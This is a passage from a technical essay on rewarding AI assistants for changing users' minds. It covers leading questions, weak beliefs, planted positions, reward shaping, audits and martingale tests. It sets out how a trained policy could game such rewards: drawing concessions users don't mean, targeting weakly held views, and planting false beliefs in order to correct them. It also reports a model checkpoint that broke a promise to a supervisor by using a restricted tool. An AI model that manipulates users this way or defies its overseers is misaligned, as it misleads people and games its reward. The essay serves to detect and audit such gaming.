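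That is the same technique as the assistant's exaggeration about homework, and it can be legitimate. The counsellor uses the client's correction to find out what the client is worried about, and aims to change what the client does after the session. Counsellors paid for each correction would have a reason to exaggerate more and explore those worries less. The method also suits people who already have mixed feelings about their own behaviour, so its use in counselling is a weaker justification for leading someone towards a factual claim.

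### Two checks on a leading question

The first check on a question is whether the opposite answer is as easy to give. In the homework conversation, the mother could accept the assistant's view with "badly designed, I guess". To keep her own, she would have had to reject both the assumption that homework can be valuable and the choice she was given. The assistant could have asked, "Do you still think schools should stop setting homework, or do you see it differently now?" She could have given either answer to that in a few words.

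A developer can also measure how much the wording matters by asking randomly chosen users opposite versions of a question. Suppose 60% of one group say yes to "Is raw chicken just as safe if you don't rinse it?" and 55% of another say yes to "Is raw chicken safer if you rinse it?" If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, then

share saying yes to one version + share saying yes to the other − 1 = share who would say yes to both − share who would say no to both

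The left side is 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15, so at least 15% of users would agree with whichever version they saw, apart from sampling error. A result of zero is less informative, because people who would say yes to both versions can cancel out people who would say no to both.

The other check is whether the user's rating of her original claim changes. The developer stores the claim exactly as she first wrote it and asks her to rate it privately before and after the conversation. The homework concession fails this check because both ratings are 80. A partial change of mind can still pass. If the mother had decided that schools should keep setting reading but drop worksheets, she would probably have lowered her rating of her sweeping first sentence. The check works less well when a user's first sentence was careless, since she may lower her rating only because she has noticed what it literally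 says.

A developer needs both checks. The false memories that Chan and colleagues produced showed up in a separate questionnaire, so a rating of the original wording could miss that kind of influence, while reading the questions would reveal it. If a user concedes out of politeness after a neutral question, only her rating would show that she hasn't changed her mind. Some of Socrates' questions would be flagged as leading even though the boy could see for himself that the answer was right. A leading question is therefore a reason to examine what grounds the user had for the update, but it isn't enough by itself to dismiss the update.

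## Weakly held and planted positions

Both of those checks start from a claim the user brought to the conversation. But a belief-revision reward applies to a change in any belief, so an assistant can earn it by raising a subject on which the user will easily change their mind, or by planting a belief and then correcting it.

### Subjects on which people have no settled view

The mother in the homework conversation has watched her son struggle with worksheets every night, but suppose she has never considered whether national or local government should run schools. If the assistant asks, she might type "local, I suppose", because the question seems to call for an answer. After a paragraph about unequal funding between districts, she might reply "good point, national then". The detector would mark a reversal, although she had hardly any view to revise. Her private reports might also confirm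 the reversal, with her rating for local control falling from 55 to 35.

Political scientists call answers like her first one *non-attitudes*. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions over several years. On some questions, so many people switched sides, in no consistent direction, that he concluded many were answering almost at random. Critics have since blamed vague questions for some of the switching. Either way, a single answer doesn't show that the person held that view before being asked.

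Psychologists call the degree to which a position is firmly held *attitude strength*. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty (1995) described strong attitudes as ones that last, resist challenge and influence what people think and do. Liu and colleagues drew on their work for one type of simulated user, which holds a belief with high certainty and needs evidence before changing it. Two people may both rate a claim at 70 even though one would give it up far more readily than the other. A reward based on ratings or concessions gives the same credit for persuading either person, so an assistant can earn it much more easily from the one who holds the view weakly.

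### Persuading neutral and committed models

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, compared targets with and without an opinion. The targets were 13 AI assistants. A language model played a user who argued for one side over five turns, and another model judged which side, if any, the assistant took in its last reply. The 38 topics, all in Brazilian Portuguese, ranged from abortion to pension reform.

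To find out where each assistant stood, the researchers first had the simulated user explore the topic without taking a side. The assistant stayed neutral in 55 combinations of assistant and topic. For each of these, every persuader argued for one side in one conversation and the opposite side in another. The researchers also sampled 200 combinations in which the assistant had taken a side, and had each persuader argue against that side. The table shows how often the assistant ended up on the persuader's side.

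| Persuader | Neutral assistants | Committed assistants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% | 12.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% | 21.6 points |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% | 18.7 points |

The strongest persuader beat the weakest by 6.3 percentage points when the target assistant was neutral and by 12.4 points when it was committed to a position. The persuader's strength therefore mattered about half as much with neutral targets.

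A policy in training could gain more by choosing easier targets than by arguing better. Sabiazinho-4 would gain 12.4 points with committed assistants if it became as persuasive as Opus 4.6, but 18.7 points if it switched to neutral assistants without improving its arguments.

The main limitation is that every target was a model. The study also doesn't test whether the two gaps differ by more than chance, and with samples this small they may not. The neutral and committed groups contained different mixes of assistants and topics, and a committed assistant had further to move because it started on one side instead of in the middle. Some of the labels are also unreliable. When the researchers ran 148 conversations a second time with the same settings, the verdict matched in only 79%.

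### Formulas that favour small, easy changes

A reward of 1 per concession already favours weak beliefs, because they take the least work to change. Some finer-grained rewards add a preference of their own. One example is ToMAP's scaling by the room left to move. If S is the agreement score before the turn and ΔS is the change, then

reward = ΔS/(1 − S) for a rise, and ΔS/S for a fall

Moving agreement from 0.8 to 0.9 pays 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 pays 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The same amount of movement earns four times as much from someone who already mostly agrees. (These numbers are only illustrative, since S moves in steps of 0.125. A rise from 0.75 to 0.875 also pays 0.5.)

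Han and colleagues chose this formula because they think agreement is harder to raise when it is already high, and they wanted to encourage persuaders to reinforce claims that the listener partly accepts. That is reasonable in ToMAP, where the developer assigns the claim. If the policy could choose the claim, the formula would reward it for finding claims the user already nearly believes and bringing her to full agreement.

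The formula also rewards slow progress more than fast progress if a developer adds up the rewards over a conversation. A single jump from 0.2 to 0.9 gets a reward of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, but seven steps of 0.1 get 1.72 in total, so a policy could almost double its reward by spreading its argument over several turns. ToMAP avoids this because it trains each turn on that turn's reward alone.

### Supplying the belief to be corrected

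An assistant that can't find a weakly held belief to change may be able to plant one. A *planted position* is a view that the assistant attributes to the user or induces in her, and then gets credit for changing.

Suppose a user asks how long to roast a chicken. The assistant replies, "You may be relying on clear juices to tell you it's done, but colour isn't a reliable sign. Use a thermometer and look for 74°C." The user has cooked with a thermometer for years, so she types "yes, good point about the thermometer". The transcript appears to show her accepting a correction to a mistaken belief, but she never held that belief.

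The assistant could also create the error. It might tell her that the chicken is done when the juices run clear, then correct itself three messages later. This time her belief really does change, and for a good reason, but she ends up no better informed than if the assistant had told her the truth at the start. If she leaves before the correction, she may serve undercooked chicken.

People can come to hold false beliefs about themselves in this way. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it after initially denying it.

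### Choice blindness

Misattributing a view to someone could work as a strategy because people often don't object, as research on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that an outcome isn't the one you chose, suggests. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

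Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

Some of the statements on the survey's first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

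The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also restated each position, asking "so you do agree that...?" At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants. Three raters, who judged the transcripts without knowing the original ratings, found that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one reversed answer.

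Participants noticed reversals more often when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that an opinion isn't real if its owner fails to notice its reversal, because it would imply that half of Swedes have no articulated views on the most visible moral issues in the country. They also suggest that going along with a reversal may show an openness that suits difficult questions. On either reading, a user's fluent defence of a position is poor evidence that she held it before the assistant attributed it to her.

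### Do planted opinions last?

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), students and others on a Swedish campus used a tablet to rate 12 political statements from 0 to 100, along with their confidence in each rating. The software then moved two of the ratings across the midpoint, and the experimenter went over them with the participant. Half of the participants only confirmed what each rating meant, while the others also explained their reasons. All participants could change a rating by pressing a button. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

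The researchers ran the experiment with 140 people and repeated it with 232. The table shows how much further people moved towards the false answer after accepting an altered rating than after correcting one.

| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered ratings that participants accepted | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Average confidence in ratings they accepted | 56 | 58 |
| Average confidence in ratings they corrected | 70 | 77 |
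| Extra shift a few minutes later | 21.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Extra shift a week later | 13.3 points | 13.8 points |

The confidence figures support the link between planting and weak beliefs in people too, because participants were more likely to let the software overwrite an opinion they had been less sure of. This also complicates the comparison, since the people who accepted a change may have had less stable views to begin with. The software chose at random which ratings to alter, so a fairer test compares all the altered ratings, including those participants corrected, with the unaltered ones. The altered ratings moved 12 to 13 points further after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 points further after a week.

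Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had explained it shifted about 10 points more in the second rating than those who had only confirmed it. The length of the explanation made no measurable difference. Asking "Why do you think that?" after a misattribution may help the planted view stick, though it is usually a good question for an assistant to ask. Private reports before and after would have recorded these shifts as changes of belief, but the shifts weren't genuine revision, because nobody gave the participants an argument for the false answers.

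Other evidence on how long such effects last is mixed. Strandberg and colleagues note that in a study using faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), preferences shifted at first but the effect was gone a week later. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* describes further studies run close to real elections, and also finds that invented reasons play an important part.

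An assistant would probably have less success at planting positions than these researchers did, because their participants saw what seemed to be their own answers, while a chatbot's user can scroll up and see what she typed. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could come closer to the experiment's conditions by telling her what she supposedly said last month.

### Which movements the reward counts

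If an assistant can lower a user's belief as well as raise it, its total reward depends on which movements count. Suppose a user rates a claim at 30 out of 100, and the assistant argues her up to 70, back down to 30, and up to 70 again. If the reward counts every movement, the assistant receives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. If it counts only the net change from her baseline, the assistant receives 0.4, the same as if it had stopped after its first argument.

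The table adds a user who is at 70 throughout, but whom the assistant describes as being at 30.

| What the reward pays for | Moves from 30 to 70 | Moves 30, 70, 30, 70 | Stays at 70, described as 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Net change from the start inferred from the transcript | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Net change from a baseline measured first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Rewarding net change stops the assistant from gaining by moving a user's view back and forth, but it doesn't help if the assistant can plant the view used as the baseline. The developer also has to measure the baseline before the assistant's first message, because a rating taken later, just before the assistant starts to argue, could already include the effect of a planted view.

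### Potential-based shaping

Researchers ran into the problem of back-and-forth rewards long before they trained chatbots. Developers often use a technique called *shaping*, which gives a learning agent extra rewards for progress towards a goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to its destination, without penalising it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap.

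Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, provided the standard solution. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and makes the extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ equal to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and smaller if they count less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over three turns add up to

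[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. So a loop that ends where it began earns no net reward, however many turns it takes.

For a belief-revision reward, the potential Φ can be the distance between the user's current rating and her baseline, so a change in either direction counts. When her rating goes 30, 70, 30, 70, Φ goes 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4. The assistant earns 0.4, loses 0.4 and earns 0.4 again, for a total of 0.4.

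Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that don't have this form. ToMAP's reward doesn't have it either, because its formula divides gains and losses by different amounts. Raising agreement from 0.75 to 0.875 earns 0.5, and letting it fall back loses 0.125/0.875, or about 0.14. The round trip therefore earns a net reward of about 0.36 with no lasting change in agreement. Such a loop gains reward when its midpoint is above 0.5 and loses reward when it is below. ToMAP's training gave the persuader no incentive to use one, because it trained on each turn's reward separately and the turn that lowered agreement would have lost reward.

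Adding potential-based shaping to an existing reward is also guaranteed not to change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

That guarantee doesn't apply to a belief-revision reward. In a conversation that ends, the guarantee holds only if the final potential is the same whatever the policy does, so that the extra rewards add up to an amount the policy can't influence. But a belief-revision reward is meant to depend on what the user believes at the end. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward for changes in hidden answers favours a higher final belief and so doesn't in general preserve the best policy.

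The cancellation also applies only within a single conversation. If an assistant moves a user from 30 to 70 on Monday and back to 30 on Thursday, and the developer measures a new baseline each time, the assistant earns 0.4 twice. Keeping Monday's baseline would fix this, but then the assistant would lose reward on Thursday even if new evidence gave the user a good reason to change back.

### What a measured baseline leaves open

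Liu and colleagues could easily measure a baseline because each scenario had a fixed proposal, and they could question the simulated user about it before the persuader's first message. In an ordinary conversation, the developer doesn't know in advance which claims will come up. She could ask users beforehand about a long list of subjects, but that would be tedious, and some users would make up opinions just to answer.

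A narrower rule is to reward only changes of mind about claims that the user stated before the assistant had said anything about the subject. In a sample of conversations, the developer could hold back the assistant's first reply until the user has rated her claim. This rule would also stop the assistant from choosing an easy topic, but the assistant would get no reward for correcting a mistake that came up later, even a serious one. To find out whether users have settled views, the developer could offer a "no opinion" option and ask some users for the same rating twice, a few days apart, before any conversation.

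Measuring a user's view beforehand does more to protect the reward calculation than to protect the user from planted views. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study had all rated the statements themselves shortly before, and they still accepted about half of the altered answers. With a measured baseline, a policy can no longer earn reward by planting a view and then removing it, but it may still earn reward by planting a view and leaving it there.

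Suppose a user's true rating is 70, but the assistant tells her it is 30, and her private rating then falls 21 points to 49. A reward for net change in either direction gives the assistant 0.21 for this, even if the baseline was measured perfectly. If the assistant then corrects itself and she returns to 70, it loses the 0.21. The developer therefore also has to check what caused the change.

### Giving more weight to confident beliefs

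One way to discourage an assistant from seeking out weak beliefs is to multiply the reward by the user's initial confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = c × size of the net change

A user who is 0.9 confident and moves by 0.2 then earns the policy 0.18, while a user who is 0.2 confident and moves by 0.6 earns it 0.12. The developer should ask users how confident they are in the particular claim. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study were more confident in the ratings they corrected, whereas the general strength of people's moral opinions did not predict who would notice a reversal in Hall and colleagues' study.

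The weight gives the policy an incentive to make users sound more confident before it argues with them. If the detector estimates confidence from the transcript, the assistant can say "You seem quite sure about that" and wait for the user to agree. For a change of 0.4, raising the apparent value of c from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the reward from 0.12 to 0.32.

The assistant could also actually make the user more confident. Strandberg and colleagues review experiments in which people became more confident in their attitudes after thinking about something for up to five minutes instead of one, or after arguing for an estimate. An assistant might therefore ask a user to explain her reasons at length to increase its reward for changing her mind. Measuring confidence along with the baseline, before the first message, removes the gain from both tactics.

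A harder problem is that confident people are often right. If a user is 0.95 confident that cooking kills bacteria, the assistant would earn one of the largest rewards for talking them out of it. Without some check on the evidence, the weight would encourage the assistant to attack well-founded beliefs as well as mistaken ones.

Using how extreme a rating is as a substitute for confidence would cause a different error. Extremity and confidence were strongly correlated in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments (0.64 and 0.71), but someone who has studied a question and found the evidence evenly balanced may be very confident in a rating of 50. Weighting by extremity would treat her as having no view.

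### Helping people form new views

A good objection to weighting rewards by users' initial confidence is that it discourages useful conversations about unfamiliar subjects. A voter facing a ballot measure she has never heard of, or a patient choosing between two treatments, may have no settled view and badly need one. An assistant that helps either of them understand the choice may do more good than one that wins an argument about rinsing chicken, but it would receive almost no reward.

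However, a large change in her rating wouldn't show that the assistant had helped. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.6 won over a neutral assistant in 92 of 110 conversations. Each of the 55 combinations appeared once with each side of the argument, so Opus 4.6 must have persuaded the same assistant of opposite positions in at least 37 of them. People may be harder to sway than these models, but a voter gains little from adopting a position if the assistant could have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily.

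A developer could classify these conversations as forming a view rather than revising one, and leave them out of the belief-revision reward without penalising them. To reward them too, the developer could test whether the user can explain the best case for each option and say what would change their mind. An assistant could then earn full credit even if the user was still undecided at the end.

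## Auditing a trained policy for gaming

When a policy trained on a belief-revision reward gets more concessions than before, its developer needs to find out why. A sensible audit starts by comparing what users concede with what they privately report. The developer then experiments, changing the policy's messages or the side it argues for to see whether the concessions change too. Most of this requires real users, because the policy may have learned the weaknesses of the simulated user it trained with. The audit also requires saved versions of the policy from different points in training (*checkpoints*), including the untrained original, because many of the results mean little without a comparison.

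### Concessions and private reports over training

At each checkpoint, a new group of people rates a claim privately, discusses it with the policy and rates it again. The developer counts the concessions per 100 conversations and the changes in private ratings large enough to qualify as a change of mind. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern in these counts.

| Concessions | Private changes | Likely explanation |
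|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise about as much | The policy is changing more minds, though not necessarily by giving good reasons |
| Rise | Stay level | The policy gets more concessions from users who haven't changed their minds |
| Rise | Fall | A tactic that draws concessions has replaced arguments that used to persuade people |
| Stay level | Rise | Users are changing their minds without saying so, or the detector is missing it |

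The two totals can match even if different users account for them, so she should also calculate the share of concessions backed by a change in the same user's ratings. Small samples make this share unreliable. With 160 concessions at each checkpoint, a fall from 55% to 45% could be due to chance, but a fall from 60% to 40% almost certainly isn't. If 40% of conversations end in a concession, she needs 400 conversations per checkpoint to get 160 concessions, which would cost about $1,000 at the rate Moore and colleagues paid.

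Ratings also drift without any persuasion. The developer can estimate this drift with a control group that discusses an unrelated subject between the two ratings. She should also look at the most deferential users separately, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with almost everyone else.

### Counting requests and leading questions

The next step is to count how often the policy asks for a concession, presupposes its conclusion, offers a forced choice or makes agreement the quickest way to end the conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for this. In its experiments, people discussed reasoning questions with an advisor, usually a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer. The researchers labelled 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as flattery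 and appeals to authority.

Two of the researchers first labelled a sample by hand. On the 140 conversations used for the final comparison, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.48 and 0.86 for every feature except misleading statements, where it was 0.36. GPT-5.5 then labelled the full set, and agreed with the two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. Direct requests for a concession should be easy to label. Presuppositions may be harder, more like misleading statements, so the developer should check how well people agree on them before relying on a count.

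Suppose the untrained model asks for a concession in 5 out of 100 conversations and the trained one asks in 60. Training has favoured asking, but some of the users who say yes may mean it. The developer can compare the backed share of requested concessions with that of volunteered ones. The comparison can still mislead her, because the policy may ask only when a user already seems persuaded.

Jones and colleagues had the same difficulty with flattery. It was more common in successful conversations, but an advisor might flatter someone because that person has just agreed. They therefore looked only at the advisor's first message and adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. Early flattery was still associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success. They caution that only random assignment could establish that flattery caused the success, and the same is true of requests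 for concessions.

### Rescoring with a new detector

Some of the increase in reward may come from text that the detector mistakes for a concession. The developer can find out how much by scoring the same transcripts with a detector that was not used in training and that works differently from the original. If a language model judged the training conversations, human readers are a better choice than a second language model, which may make the same mistakes.

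Suppose the training detector marks 22 concessions per 100 conversations before training and 42 afterwards, while human readers mark 21 and 25. Most of the increase then comes from messages that only the detector counts as concessions, and a better detector should fix the problem. If the readers' count rises to 41 instead, users are conceding more often, but the policy may still be gaming the reward because the extra concessions may be unbacked.

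The developer also has to keep the new detector out of every training decision. If she uses it to choose between checkpoints, she will favour policies that happen to do well on it, and its scores will become less informative.

### Removing the arguments

If users concede because of the policy's arguments, they should concede much less often without them. The developer can have another model edit each message before the user sees it, cutting the reasons and evidence but keeping the questions. This has to happen in live conversations, because users would have replied differently to the edited messages. She randomly assigns users to receive the original messages, only the questions or only the arguments. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

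| What users receive | Concessions per 100 conversations | Private changes per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 50 | 12 |
| Only the questions | 42 | 3 |
| Only the arguments | 18 | 12 |

This would be strong evidence of gaming, because the questions alone draw most of the concessions and removing them does not reduce private changes of mind. If the questions alone had drawn few concessions, the arguments would probably be producing the concessions. The test resembles the one with the naive persuader, but it uses real users and the policy's own words.

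The closest precedent is an experiment by Jones and colleagues with 420 participants. Some saw only an AI advisor's answer, with no reasons, while the others had a conversation with the advisor. In the last round, the advisor always recommended a wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Of those who saw only the advisor's answer, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation and about 3% expected by chance. So some people gave up a correct answer just because an AI system recommended another one. Seeing only the answer removed the dialogue as well as the arguments, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

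Some questions contain an argument. For example, when Socrates asks the boy how many times larger his new square is, the question leads the boy to the evidence. The editing model should treat such questions as arguments, or they will wrongly appear to work without reasons.

### Arguing both sides

The developer can take a set of claims and randomly tell the policy to argue for or against each one, with users who initially disagree with the assigned side. If the claim is a value judgement, success on both sides isn't a fault in itself, but it means a user's final position depends heavily on which side the assistant took. If the claim is factual, a policy that succeeds as often with the wrong answer as with the right one is persuading people by means that don't depend on being right.

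A policy may abandon the side it is assigned. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, language models gave up their position in 8.0% of conversations where they had to argue for a false answer, but in only 1 of 1,467 where the answer was true. With participants who disagreed at the start, the models succeeded 71% of the time if they held their position and 8% if they gave it up. The developer should report these cases separately, because abandoning a false claim is good behaviour even though it counts as a failure to persuade.

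Because the policy is told which side to take, this check measures what it can do, so the auditor should also record which side it takes when nobody tells it. The people in the test may come to believe something false. Jones and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the study involved some deception and gave them all the correct answers afterwards.

### Success on true and false claims

The developer can use the same conversations to compare success on true and false claims, but she has to account for how confident people were beforehand. Jones and colleagues' participants first answered 30 questions with known answers, on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, one at a time, and answered each again on a second form. The advisor succeeded if the participant chose the advisor's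 answer on that form, which is closer to a private report than to a concession.

An advisor's past accuracy can reveal whether it is right this time, so the researchers pooled only discussions in which past accuracy gave no such clue and a language model disagreed with the participant. In participants' first discussions, the models succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for the truth and 60% when arguing for a falsehood. In final discussions, the rates were 81% and 78%, a difference that could be due to chance.

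The questions differed between first and final discussions, so the results don't show that the truth stops mattering once people get used to an advisor. First discussions were about answers that participants had been very confident in. In two of the three experiments that supplied the final discussions, the researchers deliberately chose answers that participants were unsure of, with average confidence of 21% and 23%. In the third, average confidence was 90%, and the models succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with falsehoods, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

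When the researchers modelled the effect of initial confidence across all these discussions, they estimated the following success rates.

| Participant's initial confidence | Model argues for the truth | Model argues for a falsehood | Advantage of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

The advantage comes mostly from people who were confident in a correct answer and hard to talk out of it. The pooled analysis was exploratory, but its result fits the idea that people who know something about a subject are better at spotting a bad argument.

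A policy that targets weakly held views may therefore show almost no advantage for the truth, even if its arguments are no worse than another model's. The developer should compare true and false claims that users hold with similar confidence, and do the same with the untrained model. If the advantage at 90% confidence shrinks from 17 points to 5 during training, the policy has probably learned to persuade people in ways that work whether or not it is right. The figures from Jones and colleagues aren't a standard for an honest assistant, because the researchers explicitly allowed the models to give false information.

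She should also check whether users end up more accurate. In the final discussions of the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy could not have improved much, because the models argued for false answers about half of the time, but the result shows how much people's beliefs can change without becoming more accurate.

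### The Martingale Score

Many claims that users discuss have no agreed answer. Two statistical tests can still help with these, because they need only the users' ratings. Both rely on the *martingale property* of rational belief, which is that a person's current belief should equal the belief she expects to hold later, on average. If she rated a claim at 60 but expected the evidence to bring her to 70 on average, she would already have reason to move to 70.

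The Martingale Score, from He and colleagues, is the slope β₁ in a regression of the change in belief, Δb, on the belief beforehand, b:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error, with β₁ = Cov(Δb, b)/Var(b)

If the average change is zero at every starting belief, then Δb and b have no covariance and the slope is zero. If users who start at 20 and users who start at 80 all end at 50, the first group moves up by 30 and the second moves down by 30. The change is therefore 60 points lower for the group that starts 60 points higher, so the slope is −60/60 = −1.

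A positive slope means people move further in the direction they already leaned, as they might with an assistant that flatters them. A negative slope means they move away from their starting views. A policy rewarded for any change of mind may well produce a negative slope, since someone who rates a claim at 95 has little room to move up.

When He and colleagues had language models reason step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for topics from r/ChangeMyView. A slope of 0.103 means that a belief starting 10 points higher moved about 1 point further upwards at each step. He and colleagues used another model to estimate each belief from the text, but an audit should use users' private ratings.

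The slope alone can miss some simple forms of influence. If the policy raises every user's rating by 10 points, the change is the same at every starting belief and the slope is zero. The developer therefore also needs to check the average change.

### Movement and uncertainty

The other test comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. If a rational person changes her mind a lot, she should on average become more certain, because she is learning something. For a belief π between 0 and 1, the test compares two quantities:

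movement = the sum of (change in π)² over all the steps

uncertainty reduction = π(1 − π) at the start, minus π(1 − π) at the end

For a rational person, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. In a single step from π₀ to π₁, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2π₀ − 1)(π₀ − π₁). Her expected value of π₁ is π₀, so the expected difference is zero. The same is true of each later step, so the expected total difference is also zero.

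If a user's rating goes 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, each step has a movement of 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.48. Her uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is 0. She has changed her mind three times without becoming any more certain. A developer with only the first and last ratings would find a movement of just 0.16, so this test works best with ratings collected during the conversation, although asking for them may influence the answers.

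A steady push can also pass this test. If the policy moves every user from 0.5 to 0.75, the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test wouldn't reject such data, even though the movement is completely predictable. The average change, 0.25, would reveal the push.

### Why honest conversations can fail these tests

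Both tests describe averages, and a developer can learn very little about one user from them. For a belief that starts at 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that one person's movement would have to exceed 2.69 to reject rational updating with 95% confidence, which would take 17 swings of 0.4. They recommend using the test on a group only if the group's total movement is at least 3. If each conversation contains one change of 0.2, the developer needs at least 75 conversations to reach that total.

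Noisy ratings can also look like over-reaction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this error while studying how language models choose experiments. If each rating contains random error with variance σ², the slope for a rational person becomes

−σ²/(variance of true beliefs + σ²)

and each step adds 2σ² to the movement. Suppose users' true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25, their ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and nobody changes their mind at all. The slope is −0.01/0.0725, or about −0.14, and each step appears to contain 0.02 of excess movement.

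The developer can correct the slope by having users rate the claim twice before the conversation. If b′ is the earlier rating and b the later one, the corrected slope is Cov(Δb, b′)/Cov(b, b′). The random error in b′ doesn't appear in Δb, so it can't create a false relationship between them. When Akke and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on a simulated rational agent, the slope went from −0.035 to 0.002. The correction works only if the errors in the two ratings are independent, which they won't be if users remember their first rating and repeat it. A gap of a few days between the ratings would help.

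People depart from rational updating even when nobody is gaming the reward. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In data on more than 3,000 people forecasting political events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more belief movement than uncertainty reduction. The developer should therefore compare this excess among the trained policy's users with the excess among people who discuss the same claims with the untrained model, instead of expecting it to be zero.

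The most serious limit is that the martingale property concerns only what the user could predict. An assistant often knows more than she does, so it may foresee an honest update. Suppose it explains a well-established fact, and users who rated it at 20 or 80 all end at 95. Their ratings rise by 75 and 15 points, so the slope is again −1, even though the assistant has done what it should.

Testing many unrelated claims reduces this problem. If a well-calibrated user rates ten claims at 20, about two should be true. If she learns the truth about all ten, two ratings rise by 80 and eight fall by 20, so the total change is zero. But users share some misconceptions, and correcting those will always produce predictable changes. An unusual score is therefore a reason to read the conversations and check which conclusions the evidence supported.

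### Does the policy follow what graders reward?

A policy may ask for concessions out of a habit that training reinforced, or because it has some representation of what earns reward and acts on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a way to detect the second cause. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as the detector.

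The researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another authority, such as the model's developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers use documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

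Their blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the *grader gap* as

rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't − rate when the preferences are reversed

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. That gap of 78 points was up from 16 points (40% and 24%) at an earlier checkpoint.

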